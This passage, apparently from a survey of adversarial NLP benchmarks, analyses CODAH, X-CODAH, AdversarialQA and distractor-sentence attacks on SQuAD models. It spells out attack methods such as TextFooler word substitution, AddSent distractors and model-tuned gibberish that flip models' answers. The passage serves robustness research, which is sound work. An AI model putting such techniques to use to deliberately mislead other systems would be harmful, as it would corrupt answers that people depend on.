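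More CODAH training questions would have raised GPT-1's score, though perhaps not to the human level. In the first version, GPT-1 scored 49.5% with about 560 training questions, 57.1% with 1,120 and 62.4% with 2,240. The first doubling added 7.6 points and the second added 5.3. Even if every further doubling also added 5.3 points, GPT-1 would need well over 100,000 questions to match people.

### Answering without the question

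Chen and colleagues also trained and tested BERT on the four endings alone, with the prompt and subject removed. It scored 52.2%, where guessing would give 25%. With the full question it scored 67.5%, so it could get almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing from the endings alone. In the first version, GPT-1 scored 53.9% on the same test, which Chen and colleagues observed is equivalent to narrowing four options down to two.

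They offered two explanations. The endings may contain annotation artifacts, for example if right answers tend to have a certain length, or some wrong endings may be absurd whatever the prompt is. In one, somebody picks up his phone and calls his mother to tell her that he doesn't have his phone. In another, a football player celebrates a field goal by turning into a fish. Rejecting such endings is a legitimate test of common sense, though an easier one than the full question.

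The two explanations make different predictions, and a few experiments could separate them:

- **People who see only the endings.** If they also score around 50%, and mostly on the questions that BERT gets right, absurd options are the likely cause. If they score close to 25%, BERT is probably using artifacts.
- **A pretrained model without fine-tuning.** It could rank the endings by how probable it finds each one. It would have had no chance to learn the habits of CODAH's writers, so a high score would point to absurd options.
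- **A simple classifier that sees only surface features,** such as length and punctuation. A score near 50% would point to artifacts.

Chen and colleagues gave examples of absurd endings but did not count them, so their frequency is unknown. It also affects how to interpret the 28-point gain from CODAH training. If BERT learned artifacts from the CODAH questions, part of that gain came from a new shortcut rather than from adapting to a new kind of question, and the questions are harder than the 69.5% score suggests.

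### Better pretraining and synthetic questions

RoBERTa closed much of the remaining gap within about a year. In *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it on CODAH alone and measured 82.3%, compared with BERT's 67.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to BERT, because Yang and colleagues kept the run that did best on validation questions out of ten, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged three runs. Yang and colleagues also had to choose their own five-way division of the questions. Even so, a 15-point difference is too large to attribute to these details. Most of CODAH's difficulty for BERT therefore came from a limit of that model's pretraining.

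Yang and colleagues then tested whether more training questions would help. Their method, G-DAUG, has a language model write them:

1. Fine-tune copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, to write prompts, right endings and wrong endings in the style of CODAH.
2. Use a RoBERTa model trained on the real questions to decide which ending of each new question is right.
3. Select 100,000 of the new questions, either at random or by a rule. One rule removes questions that would probably increase errors on the validation set, another favours varied vocabulary, and a last variant combines the two.
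4. Train a new RoBERTa on the selected questions, then on the real ones.

The four variants scored between 83.5% and 84.3%, a gain of at most 2 points over plain RoBERTa. People were still 11 points ahead. Many synthetic questions are flawed, so the small gain doesn't rule out a larger one from 100,000 good questions. When Yang and colleagues had people rate questions that the method had generated for another commonsense test, about a quarter were nonsensical, ambiguous or unanswerable.

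### Changing the words of the question

The same study tested models' brittleness on CODAH by altering the test questions in two ways. The first replaced 10% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The second used TextFooler, an attack program that finds the words most important to a model's answer and replaces them with similar ones until the answer changes. Yang and colleagues let it change only the prompt, not the endings. The table also includes back-translation, an older method that produces extra training data by translating questions into another language and back.

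| Model | CODAH | With synonyms | Loss (points) | Answers TextFooler failed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.3% | 74.7% | 7.6 | 30.9% |
| + back-translation | 81.8% | 75.5% | 6.3 | 37.1% |
| + G-DAUG, random selection | 83.6% | 75.9% | 7.7 | 36.2% |
| + G-DAUG, harmful questions removed | 84.3% | 76.2% | 8.1 | 34.9% |
| + G-DAUG, varied vocabulary | 83.5% | 76.0% | 7.5 | 36.1% |
| + G-DAUG, both rules | 84.0% | 76.0% | 8.0 | 35.2% |

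The augmented models, which Yang and colleagues describe as more robust, score higher than plain RoBERTa on questions altered with synonyms. But they also score higher on the original questions and lose about as much accuracy when the synonyms are introduced, so the synthetic questions improved accuracy without making the models more robust to synonym changes. The benefit is clearer against TextFooler, at 4 to 5 points, though back-translation helped more there and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

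The loss reflects brittleness only where the altered questions still have the same answer. CODAH is a poor fit for synonym replacement because some of its questions depend on the exact word. "Break the frost" is no longer an idiom, and "range" is a synonym of "compass" only in a sense unrelated to architects. Yang and colleagues reported no human scores for the altered questions, so an unknown part of the 7.6-point loss may come from questions that the program spoiled.

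On CODAH, TextFooler changed 69% of plain RoBERTa's answers, replacing about 16% of the words on average. On three other commonsense tests, it changed between 82.6% and 95.5% of answers. RoBERTa may have been more stable on CODAH partly because the endings alone often identify the right answer, as BERT's result without the prompt suggests. The attack edited only the prompt, so it couldn't remove that evidence.

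### X-CODAH: the same questions in other languages

Lin and colleagues created a different kind of shift by changing only the language of CODAH's questions. Their dataset, X-CODAH, has 1,000 test questions in English, machine-translated into 15 other languages. They first removed questions with emotional content or with keywords about social customs, such as weddings, because the right answer might differ between cultures. To check the translations, they translated each question back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much.

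They fine-tuned each model only on English questions, about 7,000 of them from SWAG because CODAH is so small, and then tested it in every language. The best existing multilingual model, the large version of XLM-R, scored 66.4% in English and averaged 55.3% in the other languages. Its scores in those languages ranged from 60.9% in Spanish to 46.6% in Urdu and 42.2% in Swahili. RoBERTa, which trained only on English text, scored 81.6% on the English questions, so XLM-R trailed it by 15 points even in English.

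Lin and colleagues gave XLM-R additional pretraining in which it picks the sensible statement from a set written in different languages. This raised its English score to 69.9% and its average across all 16 languages from 56.0% to 58.3%. Scores also rose in some languages absent from the additional training data, including Arabic and Swahili.

Scores may be lower outside English partly because XLM-R's pretraining data included 301 gigabytes of English but only 1.6 of Swahili. Quantity doesn't explain everything, since the model did better in Italian, with 30 gigabytes, than in Russian, with 278. Translation can also damage a question, especially one that depends on an English idiom or a word with two meanings. The improved model's accuracy on idioms fell from 69.9% in English to 41.0% in Urdu. Testing people in each language would show how many questions they can still answer after translation,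 but Lin and colleagues checked only the English and Chinese versions by hand. X-CODAH is therefore better for comparing models within a language than for measuring how much common sense a model loses between languages.

### Public questions as training data

Later papers have reused CODAH despite its small size. *SalKG* (2021) used it to test models that draw on a database of linked facts, and found modest improvements. *Leveraging Knowledge in Multilingual Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) supplied dictionary definitions along with X-CODAH's questions, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still used X-CODAH as a benchmark.

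However, publication has made new CODAH scores harder to interpret, because models can now train on its questions. *Vera* (2023) introduced a model that judges whether statements are plausible and tested it on 2,776 CODAH questions that it had not trained on. Google's Flan-T5, one of the models used for comparison, had CODAH in its training data. A high score from such a model cannot show that it handles unfamiliar questions, because it may have seen the same questions and their answers during training.

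## AdversarialQA: questions kept only when a model fails them

Unlike CODAH, AdversarialQA contains only questions that a particular model answered incorrectly. Bartolo and colleagues repeated the collection with three models of very different strength, so we can compare how the choice of model affects the questions people write and what other models can learn from them.

### The "Beat the AI" protocol

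Bartolo and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD1.1, then used the same procedure with each model to collect questions it got wrong. A worker saw a randomly chosen SQuAD1.1 passage, a warning that the AI was "quite smart", and advice to avoid the passage's own words. The worker wrote a question with only one answer in the passage and highlighted the shortest span that gave it. The model then answered without seeing that span. The worker beat the model if the F1 between the two spans was 40% or less, and otherwise changed the question or wrote another.

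A worker earned $2 per passage for writing up to five questions that the model answered incorrectly. This took 9 to 12 minutes on average, so the pay was roughly $10 to $13 an hour.

The 40% rule occasionally counts a partly right answer as a failure. Suppose the worker highlights three words and the model returns a span of 13 words that includes them. Precision is 3/13 and recall is 1, so F1 is 37.5%, below the threshold, and the model fails. Such partial overlaps explain why the original models score 5 or 6 F1, rather than 0, on the questions they failed.

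Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of their attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%. The order is as expected, but the differences are small given that RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD1.1 is 16 points higher than BiDAF's.

Each of the three runs produced 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

### Checking that people can answer

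Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can also let in bad questions, so Bartolo and colleagues screened the workers and checked their work. Of the 1,386 workers who completed the training task, 752 qualified. The researchers then read a sample of each worker's output after every batch. In total, they removed 99 workers for poor quality, along with all their questions.

As a further check, three other crowdworkers tried to answer each validation and test question, and the question stayed only if at least one answer matched the writer's. Of the questions written against BiDAF, 88.0% passed, compared with 85.4% for BERT and 82.6% for RoBERTa. The training questions were not checked individually, but Bartolo and colleagues dropped everything by workers who had fewer than half of their checked questions pass.

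Bartolo and colleagues note that questions tend to become more complex as the opposing model gets stronger, which would explain the falling pass rate. A rising share of faulty questions could also explain it. If a worker highlights the wrong span, a model that finds the right one is marked wrong, so faulty questions are nearly always kept, while sound ones are kept only when the model fails. A stronger model therefore excludes more of the sound questions but few of the faulty ones, and the share of faulty questions rises even if workers make mistakes at a constant rate.

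The published figures fit this explanation surprisingly well. Multiplying the workers' win rate by the share of questions that failed the check gives the failures as a share of all attempts:

| Opponent | Attempts won | Failed the check | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 14.6% | 6.9% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |

About 7% of attempts in every run would have produced a question whose answer no validator could match. This estimate is rough because the check also removes some valid but hard questions, as Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it means the falling pass rate is weak evidence that the questions became harder for people.

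AdversarialQA does not test abstention. Workers had to write questions that the passage answers, and the researchers removed test questions for which no validator found the writer's answer. A model therefore loses nothing by always returning a span and can only lose points by abstaining when unsure. A high score on AdversarialQA can't be used to predict how the same model would handle SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions.

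The human scores come from the same validators: for each question, Bartolo and colleagues picked one at random and compared that person's answer with the writer's. On the test sets, people scored 78.5 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, 76.9 on those against BERT and 73.7 on those against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues see a clear trend towards harder questions. The RoBERTa set looks harder for people than the other two, but the difference between the BiDAF and BERT sets is doubtful. People's exact-match score was higher on the BERT set (63.9) than on the BiDAF set (62.6), and their F1 on the BERT set differs by 2.6 points between validation and test questions.

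These human scores are well below 100 partly because each compares one untrained person's span with one reference span, so a disagreement over where the answer ends lowers the score. However, the check had already removed the questions that all three validators missed, which probably raises them. A model that scores 78.5 on the BiDAF set matches a typical crowdworker, but a careful reader could do better.

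### How the questions differ from SQuAD's

Questions in all three sets average about 10 words, as in SQuAD1.1, but they share fewer words with the passage, which makes word overlap less useful as a shortcut. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD1.1, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. The answers are also less often dates, names or numbers and more often ordinary nouns and verb phrases, so a model gains less by picking any span of the right type.

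Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 validation questions from each dataset according to what answering them requires, giving each question up to three of 13 labels. For 57% of the SQuAD1.1 questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question, compared with 42% in Natural Questions and 8% in the BiDAF set. The adversarial questions involved more paraphrase than SQuAD's. They also required more outside knowledge and more multi-step inference, increasingly so when written against stronger models.

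The examples below paraphrase the passages and quote the questions.

| The reader has to | The passage | The question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside knowledge | A 1988 film starred Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean. | "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" | Sting |
| Combine two statements | Tamara de Lempicka married Tadeusz Łempicki. She represented the Art Deco style better than anyone. | "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" | Łempicki |
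| Compare | Bert Bolin became chair in 1988 and Robert Watson in 1997. | "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?" | Bert Bolin |
| Narrow down a list | The witnesses to an engagement were four men, plus Lucas Cranach the Elder and his wife. | "Whose partner could testify to the couple's agreement to marry?" | Lucas Cranach the Elder |

Workers also beat the models in ways that have little to do with reasoning. The sample questions on AdversarialQA's website include "What was Katharina's last name?", which BiDAF answered incorrectly although the passage begins with Martin Luther marrying Katharina von Bora. A worker playing against BERT referred to Kenya's new constitution as "a radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines for a country". Wording like this removes the overlap with the passage, but it also makes the question tiring for people. One question written against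 RoBERTa, about which letter the abbreviation for acid anhydrides begins and ends with, tests spelling more than comprehension.

Each set also reflects the weaknesses of the model used to collect it. Comparisons make up 11% of the labelled questions in the BiDAF set but only 1% in the BERT set and 3% in the RoBERTa set, probably because BiDAF was bad at comparisons and workers noticed. These percentages are imprecise because they come from samples of 100, but the difference between 11% and 1% is unlikely to be chance.

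### Retraining the model that failed

Each original model scores 0.0 exact match on its own set by construction. Bartolo and colleagues tested how much of this failure was due to the type of model and how much to the individual trained copy. They trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples, then averaged the copies' scores on the test questions.

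| Model, tested on its own set | Original copy, EM | New copies, EM | People, EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 58.7 |

New copies of RoBERTa with the same design, pretraining and training questions correctly answer about one in six of the questions that the original got wrong. The original's mistakes on the questions the new copies get right were therefore accidents of one training run. A model gets borderline questions right in some runs and wrong in others. A collection of one run's failures includes the borderline questions it happened to get wrong, and another run will get some of them right.

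The right baseline for a new training method on the RoBERTa set is the score of newly trained copies of RoBERTa. A method that appears to lift RoBERTa from 0 to 16 exact match has not improved it, because newly trained copies reach that score without the method. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that future projects collect questions against several models at once, which would make the questions depend less on any single copy.

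Even so, most of the failures recur in new copies of RoBERTa, which miss 84% of the questions written against it by exact match, while people miss 41%. Other models trained on SQuAD1.1 also do poorly on these questions. BERT scores 28.9 F1, hardly better than the 26.7 of the new RoBERTa copies, and BiDAF scores 16.8. So workers writing against RoBERTa mostly found weaknesses that it shares with similar models, much as the questions students wrote against BERT for CODAH also defeated GPT-1.

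### How much more training recovers

The shared failures could come from distribution shift, since all these models had been trained only on SQuAD1.1. To test this, Bartolo and colleagues added all 30,000 training questions from the three adversarial sets to the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD1.1 | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
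| SQuAD1.1 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD1.1 and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The SQuAD1.1 column covers half of the validation questions and, like the other columns, accepts only one reference answer for each. RoBERTa scores 86.3 here, compared with 93.6 under the usual rules, because this scoring is stricter.

After training on SQuAD1.1 alone, RoBERTa trails people by 14 points on the BiDAF set, 33 on the BERT set and 47 on the RoBERTa set. The extra training reduces these gaps to 4, 12 and 21 points. By this measure, distribution shift accounts for about 69% of the gap on the BiDAF set, 65% on the BERT set and 55% on the RoBERTa set, and difficulty accounts for the rest. Both parts of the gap grow as the opponent gets stronger, but difficulty grows faster.

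The division is not exact. Training on more than 30,000 questions might have closed more of the gap. Some of the recovery may also come from a new shortcut, if RoBERTa learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Bartolo and colleagues used different passages for the training and test sets but do not mention using different writers.

Bartolo and colleagues observe that the extra training did not lower the score on SQuAD1.1, which they take as a sign that the adversarial questions expose inherent weaknesses in the models. By the logic of inoculation by fine-tuning, however, a weakness that additional examples repair is mainly a gap in the original training data. More than half of RoBERTa's apparent weakness would then be due to a lack of variety in SQuAD1.1, and only the remaining 4 to 21 points would be good candidates for a weakness in the model.

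With the same combined training data, BiDAF reaches 70.4 F1 on SQuAD1.1 but only 27.0, 29.2 and 27.4 on the three adversarial sets. Tens of thousands of similar training examples barely help it answer these adversarial questions. RoBERTa learned from the same examples, so BiDAF's low scores must be due to the model.

### Learning from questions that beat a weaker model

Adversarial questions have lasting value only if they help train models other than the one they were written to defeat, because that model soon becomes obsolete. Bartolo and colleagues tested whether questions written against BiDAF do this by training RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. For the SQuAD1.1 sample, they chose questions about the same passages as in the adversarial sets, so neither the number of questions nor the choice of passages could explain a difference in results.

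They also tested on two other datasets, keeping only questions whose answer is a span of the passage. Natural Questions was collected without a model in the loop. DROP, a reading test with many comparisons, also used BiDAF as the adversary during collection. The table gives RoBERTa's F1.

| 10,000 training questions from | SQuAD1.1 | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP | Natural Questions |
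|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD1.1 | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on the BiDAF set, which was written against a much weaker model, raises its score on the RoBERTa set from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself gives 41.0, and the difference of 1.1 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. Training on the RoBERTa set also improves results on the BiDAF and BERT sets.

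The BiDAF set gives the best result on DROP too. Bartolo and colleagues attribute this to its larger share of comparison questions, which make up 60% of the DROP questions they labelled. That seems plausible, and it illustrates how the weaknesses of the model used to filter questions affect what a later model learns from them.

Training data collected with a stronger model in the loop is less useful for answering questions from datasets collected without one. RoBERTa scores 80.0 on SQuAD1.1 after training on the BiDAF set, 75.1 after the BERT set and 72.1 after the RoBERTa set. On Natural Questions, the corresponding scores are 66.9, 63.6 and 61.6. Bartolo and colleagues suggest two explanations. Questions may become less like ordinary ones as the model in the loop improves, which fits their analysis of word overlap and reasoning. Or RoBERTa may have trouble learning from questions designed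 to make it fail, in which case a stronger model might learn more from the RoBERTa set.

Faulty answers are a third possibility. The share of questions that failed the human check rises from 12% to 17% across the three sets, and the training questions were never individually checked this way. A model trained on the RoBERTa set may therefore learn more wrong answers. Checking the training questions in the same way and repeating the experiment would show how much faulty answers affect the results.

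The disadvantage disappears when RoBERTa also trains on all of SQuAD1.1. With the RoBERTa set added, it scores 86.5 on SQuAD1.1, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD1.1 alone. Adding the RoBERTa set also helps most on the hardest questions, those in that set's own test set, where the model scores 45.9, against 43.7 with the BERT set and 42.4 with the BiDAF set. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the RoBERTa set overfits to its examples, and that many ordinary questions prevent this. Those questions would also dilute any faulty answers. Whichever explanation is right, the ranking of training sets may depend on the data they are combined with.

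The training sets in the table differ in more than whether the questions were written against an adversarial model. Other people wrote the SQuAD1.1 questions four years earlier, for different pay and without the instruction that each question must have only one answer. Bartolo and colleagues had no group of workers writing in the same interface without a model, so they cannot say how much of the 18-point gain on the RoBERTa set came from the model and how much from the new instructions, the screening of workers or the practice against BiDAF that all workers did before qualifying. Comparing the three adversarial sets with one another is fairer, though they too differ in their share of faulty questions. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues later ran a cleaner experiment in *Models in the Loop* (2021), assigning workers at random to write with or without a model.

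The test sets have a similar limitation, because each is a sample of one model's mistakes and is not meant to represent the questions people ask. A score of 52.7 on the RoBERTa set therefore does not measure how often RoBERTa would fail in ordinary use, and comparisons between models may be unfair to the one that served as the opponent.

### How the BiDAF set aged

A test built from one model's failures becomes easier as models stop making the same mistakes. Bartolo and colleagues noted this risk in 2020, when the best RoBERTa scored within 5 points of humans on the BiDAF set. Later results confirmed it. *Models in the Loop* gives scores for ELECTRA, a newer pretrained model, and *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives scores for RoBERTa. Both were trained on AdversarialQA and additional machine-written questions.

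| Model | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2020 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| RoBERTa with machine-written questions, April 2021 | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| ELECTRA with machine-written questions, December 2021 | 77.6 | 71.5 | 63.2 |
| People | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

By the end of 2021, the gap between model and human scores on the BiDAF set had fallen to 0.9 points, too small to distinguish a good model from a typical crowdworker. The gap on the RoBERTa set was still 10.5 points. Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weak model, improved much stronger models, but the BiDAF test questions soon became too easy to be a useful test.

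Researchers can also have people write questions to fool each new model, instead of using a fixed test. The 2021 RoBERTa study randomly assigned workers to different versions of the model, paid them a bonus for each question that fooled it, and had an expert check those questions. Workers fooled a RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD1.1 with 20.7% of their questions. This is much lower than the 44.0% in the original project, but workers could now submit questions that the model had answered correctly, and a question counted as fooling the model only if it passed the expert's check.

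Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled the model's score on the RoBERTa set from 26.4 to 53.1 F1, but reduced the rate at which people fooled it only to 17.6%. Adding machine-written questions about SQuAD passages then raised the score by just 5 points but halved the rate to 8.8%. The study concludes that fixed adversarial tests are a good proxy but may understate gains in robustness. Its figures suggest that the tests can also overstate gains, because a model trained on AdversarialQA gets better at its test questions, while people writing new questions can still fool it nearly as often as before.

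Researchers still use AdversarialQA, but they don't always mean the same set of questions by the name. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi (2025) use 1,000 AdversarialQA questions on 341 passages to test methods of compressing text for language models, and they deliberately leave AdversarialQA out of the training data. Those counts match the validation questions written against RoBERTa, the hardest of the three sets. According to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the three sets also make up the first round of Dynabench QA, which later rounds extended. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same sets.

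AdversarialQA is still hard for some newer models. In *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference*, Rahman, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on SQuAD and AdversarialQA without fine-tuning them. Llama 3 scored 81.0 F1 on SQuAD and 53.3 on AdversarialQA, Mistral 75.9 and 47.9, and Gemma 2 78.1 and 56.4. Giving the models a stretch of text centred on the correct answer made the task easier, though running them at reduced numerical precision was a handicap. None of the three was used to select the questions, so the drops of 22 to 28 points cannot come from selection against them. Part of the drop could still be a kind of shift, if the models' original training data included SQuAD questions, and part could be due to faulty questions. Rahman and colleagues do not report AdversarialQA's three sets separately, so it is unclear whether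 the BiDAF questions are now easy for these models and the RoBERTa questions account for most of the loss.

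## Attack experiments: adding a sentence to the passage

When a model moves from SQuAD1.1 to AdversarialQA, the writers, the instructions and the wording of the questions all change at once, so many things could explain a lower score. An attack experiment changes only one thing. The experimenter keeps each question and its answer, adds a distractor sentence to the passage, and tests the same model on both versions. The model's brittleness is the difference between the two scores:

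Δ = F1 on the original passages − F1 on the altered passages

A model that scores 90 on the original passages and 70 with the distractors has a brittleness of 20 points. As with the synonym tests on CODAH, the drop counts as brittleness only if the right answer stays the same. Adding a sentence is less likely to change the right answer than replacing words, because the original text stays in place.

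### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced this kind of test for SQuAD1.1. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
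2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar independently, and three others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or would change the answer.

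This produces up to five distractors per question. AddSent tries each at the end of the passage and keeps the one that gives the model its worst score. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random and needs no access to the model.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD1.1's development set. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent, so about 10 points of the 39-point AddSent drop came from choosing the worst sentence for each model.

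People did much better, with an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 under AddOneSent. Their F1 fell to 79.5 under AddSent, but that figure counts the worst result from up to five groups of people per question, and with that many attempts someone is likely to make a mistake whatever the passage contains. People also made different types of error. When one of the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, it chose a span from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the distractors that had fooled a BiDAF ensemble and found only one that could count as answering the question, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

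Word overlap explains much of why some attacks succeeded and others failed. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The attack also failed more often on short questions, because changing one word leaves little for the distractor to share with the question. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 AddSent examples with a method that estimates how much each question word contributes to a model's answer. A distractor could succeed if it changed an important word that the model largely ignored, but failed if it left out a word that the model relied on heavily.

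Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words of gibberish, chosen by a search that repeatedly queried the model. This lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. But the gibberish mostly exploits quirks of the particular trained model it was tuned against, so it worked much less well on others. The words that lowered a single BiDAF model to 4.8 F1 left the BiDAF ensemble at 46.4. AddSent's distractors exploit a weakness that many models share, and they fooled other models nearly as often as the model they were chosen against.

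### Does training on unanswerable questions help?

Many SQuAD2.0 questions are unanswerable because one name or adjective doesn't match the passage. AddSent's distractor sentences fail to answer the question for the same reason. A model trained on SQuAD2.0 has been trained on such mismatches, so the distractors should cause it to make fewer errors.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, which have roughly 110 to 125 million parameters, on either SQuAD1.1 or SQuAD2.0. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT pretrained to predict whole spans. Their attack was an automated form of AddOneSent. For example, for a question about the name of the body of water to the east, whose answer is the Colorado River, the program added "Sea is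 the name of the water body that is found to the west."

The table covers only answerable questions. The last two columns count questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. Tran and colleagues treated an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%.

| Model | Trained on | Original F1 | With distractor | Drop | Now a wrong span | Now abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 24.6 | 28.7% | |
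| BERT | SQuAD2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 23.2 | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | 21.0 | 24.5% | |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 26.8 | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 26.7% | |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 26.8 | 8.3% | 20.1% |

Training on unanswerable questions changes the kind of errors the distractor causes, but it does not seem to improve F1. The SQuAD2.0 versions start with lower F1, and two of the three also lose more. The distractor led RoBERTa to a new wrong span on 24.5% of questions after SQuAD1.1 training and on 8.0% after SQuAD2.0 training. Most of the SQuAD2.0 model's new errors were false abstentions. It apparently rejected the distractor but failed to select the correct answer.

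F1 gives a wrong answer and a failure to answer the same score of 0, although in many applications a wrong answer does more harm. Even if the SQuAD2.0 version of RoBERTa gave a wrong span for every question it missed on the original passages, it would give wrong spans on at most 22.5% of questions under attack. The SQuAD1.1 version gives them on at least 24.5%. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might therefore prefer the SQuAD2.0 version despite its lower F1.

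The distractors were also less well written than Jia and Liang's, because the published algorithm has no step in which people correct them. Tran and colleagues read 100 and judged 44 fluent and meaningful, 25 meaningful but not fluent, and 31 meaningless. One reads "The unkind of company of macedonian telecommunications company is geelong." The drops may therefore be larger or smaller with well-written distractors. The comparison between the two training sets is more reliable, because both versions of each model were tested on the same kind of sentence.

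### Barring abstention

Tran and colleagues then repeated the test with abstention barred, so that the SQuAD2.0 models had to return their best span.

| Model | SQuAD1.1 training: original, attacked | Drop | SQuAD2.0 training, forced to answer: original, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4, 63.8 | 24.6 | 88.5, 69.6 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5, 70.5 | 21.0 | 91.4, 75.1 | 16.4 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5, 68.6 | 22.9 | 91.3, 75.8 | 15.5 |

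The two versions of each model now start from the same score, and the SQuAD2.0 versions lose 5 to 7 fewer points under attack. Tran and colleagues call this hidden robustness.

Forcing a model trained on SQuAD2.0 to answer gives it a substantial hint, since it can then assume that the passage contains an answer. The comparison is still fair because a model trained on SQuAD1.1 has no way to abstain and so gets the same hint by design. Forced answering therefore tests which model ranks the right span higher, and by that measure SQuAD2.0 training helps.

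Results from a SQuAD2.0 model that is barred from abstaining are a poor guide to how the model would perform in use. People train a model on unanswerable questions because they expect to meet some, and a model that could never abstain would get all of those wrong. If they know that every question has an answer, they can safely bar abstention and gain the benefit. Otherwise they must choose a threshold for abstaining, and Tran and colleagues did not test whether a different threshold would keep part of the benefit.

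Comparing the attacked scores with and without abstention would also exaggerate the hidden robustness. RoBERTa's score rises 17 points without abstention, from 58.0 to 75.1. About 9 of those points come from questions where the distractor had caused a false abstention. These were 20.5% of the total, and the model's next choice on them averaged 44.7 F1 (0.205 × 44.7 ≈ 9). The other 8 points come from questions that it had missed even without the distractor, presumably by abstaining. The better measure of the benefit is the difference between the drops, which were 21.0 points with abstention and 16.4 without.

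Distractors have a less visible effect on unanswerable questions. RoBERTa's F1 on these fell only from 81.7 to 77.9, but the model wrongly began to answer 9.9% of the questions and correctly began to abstain on another 7.2%. Opposite changes like these partly cancel out in Δ, the difference between the two average scores, so Δ can make a model look more stable than it is.

### Five other datasets

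The same models were also tested with distractors on five datasets they had not been trained on. Those trained on SQuAD2.0 were again forced to answer. The scores are F1, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT.

| Dataset | SQuAD1.1 training: original, attacked | SQuAD2.0 training: original, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6, 27.6 | 59.8, 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1, 46.1 | 58.6, 43.2 |
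| TriviaQA | 62.2, 51.9 | 62.4, 57.1 |
| SearchQA | 27.1, 24.2 | 30.3, 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7, 46.7 | 57.5, 49.6 |
| Average | 54.5, 39.3 | 53.7, 42.3 |

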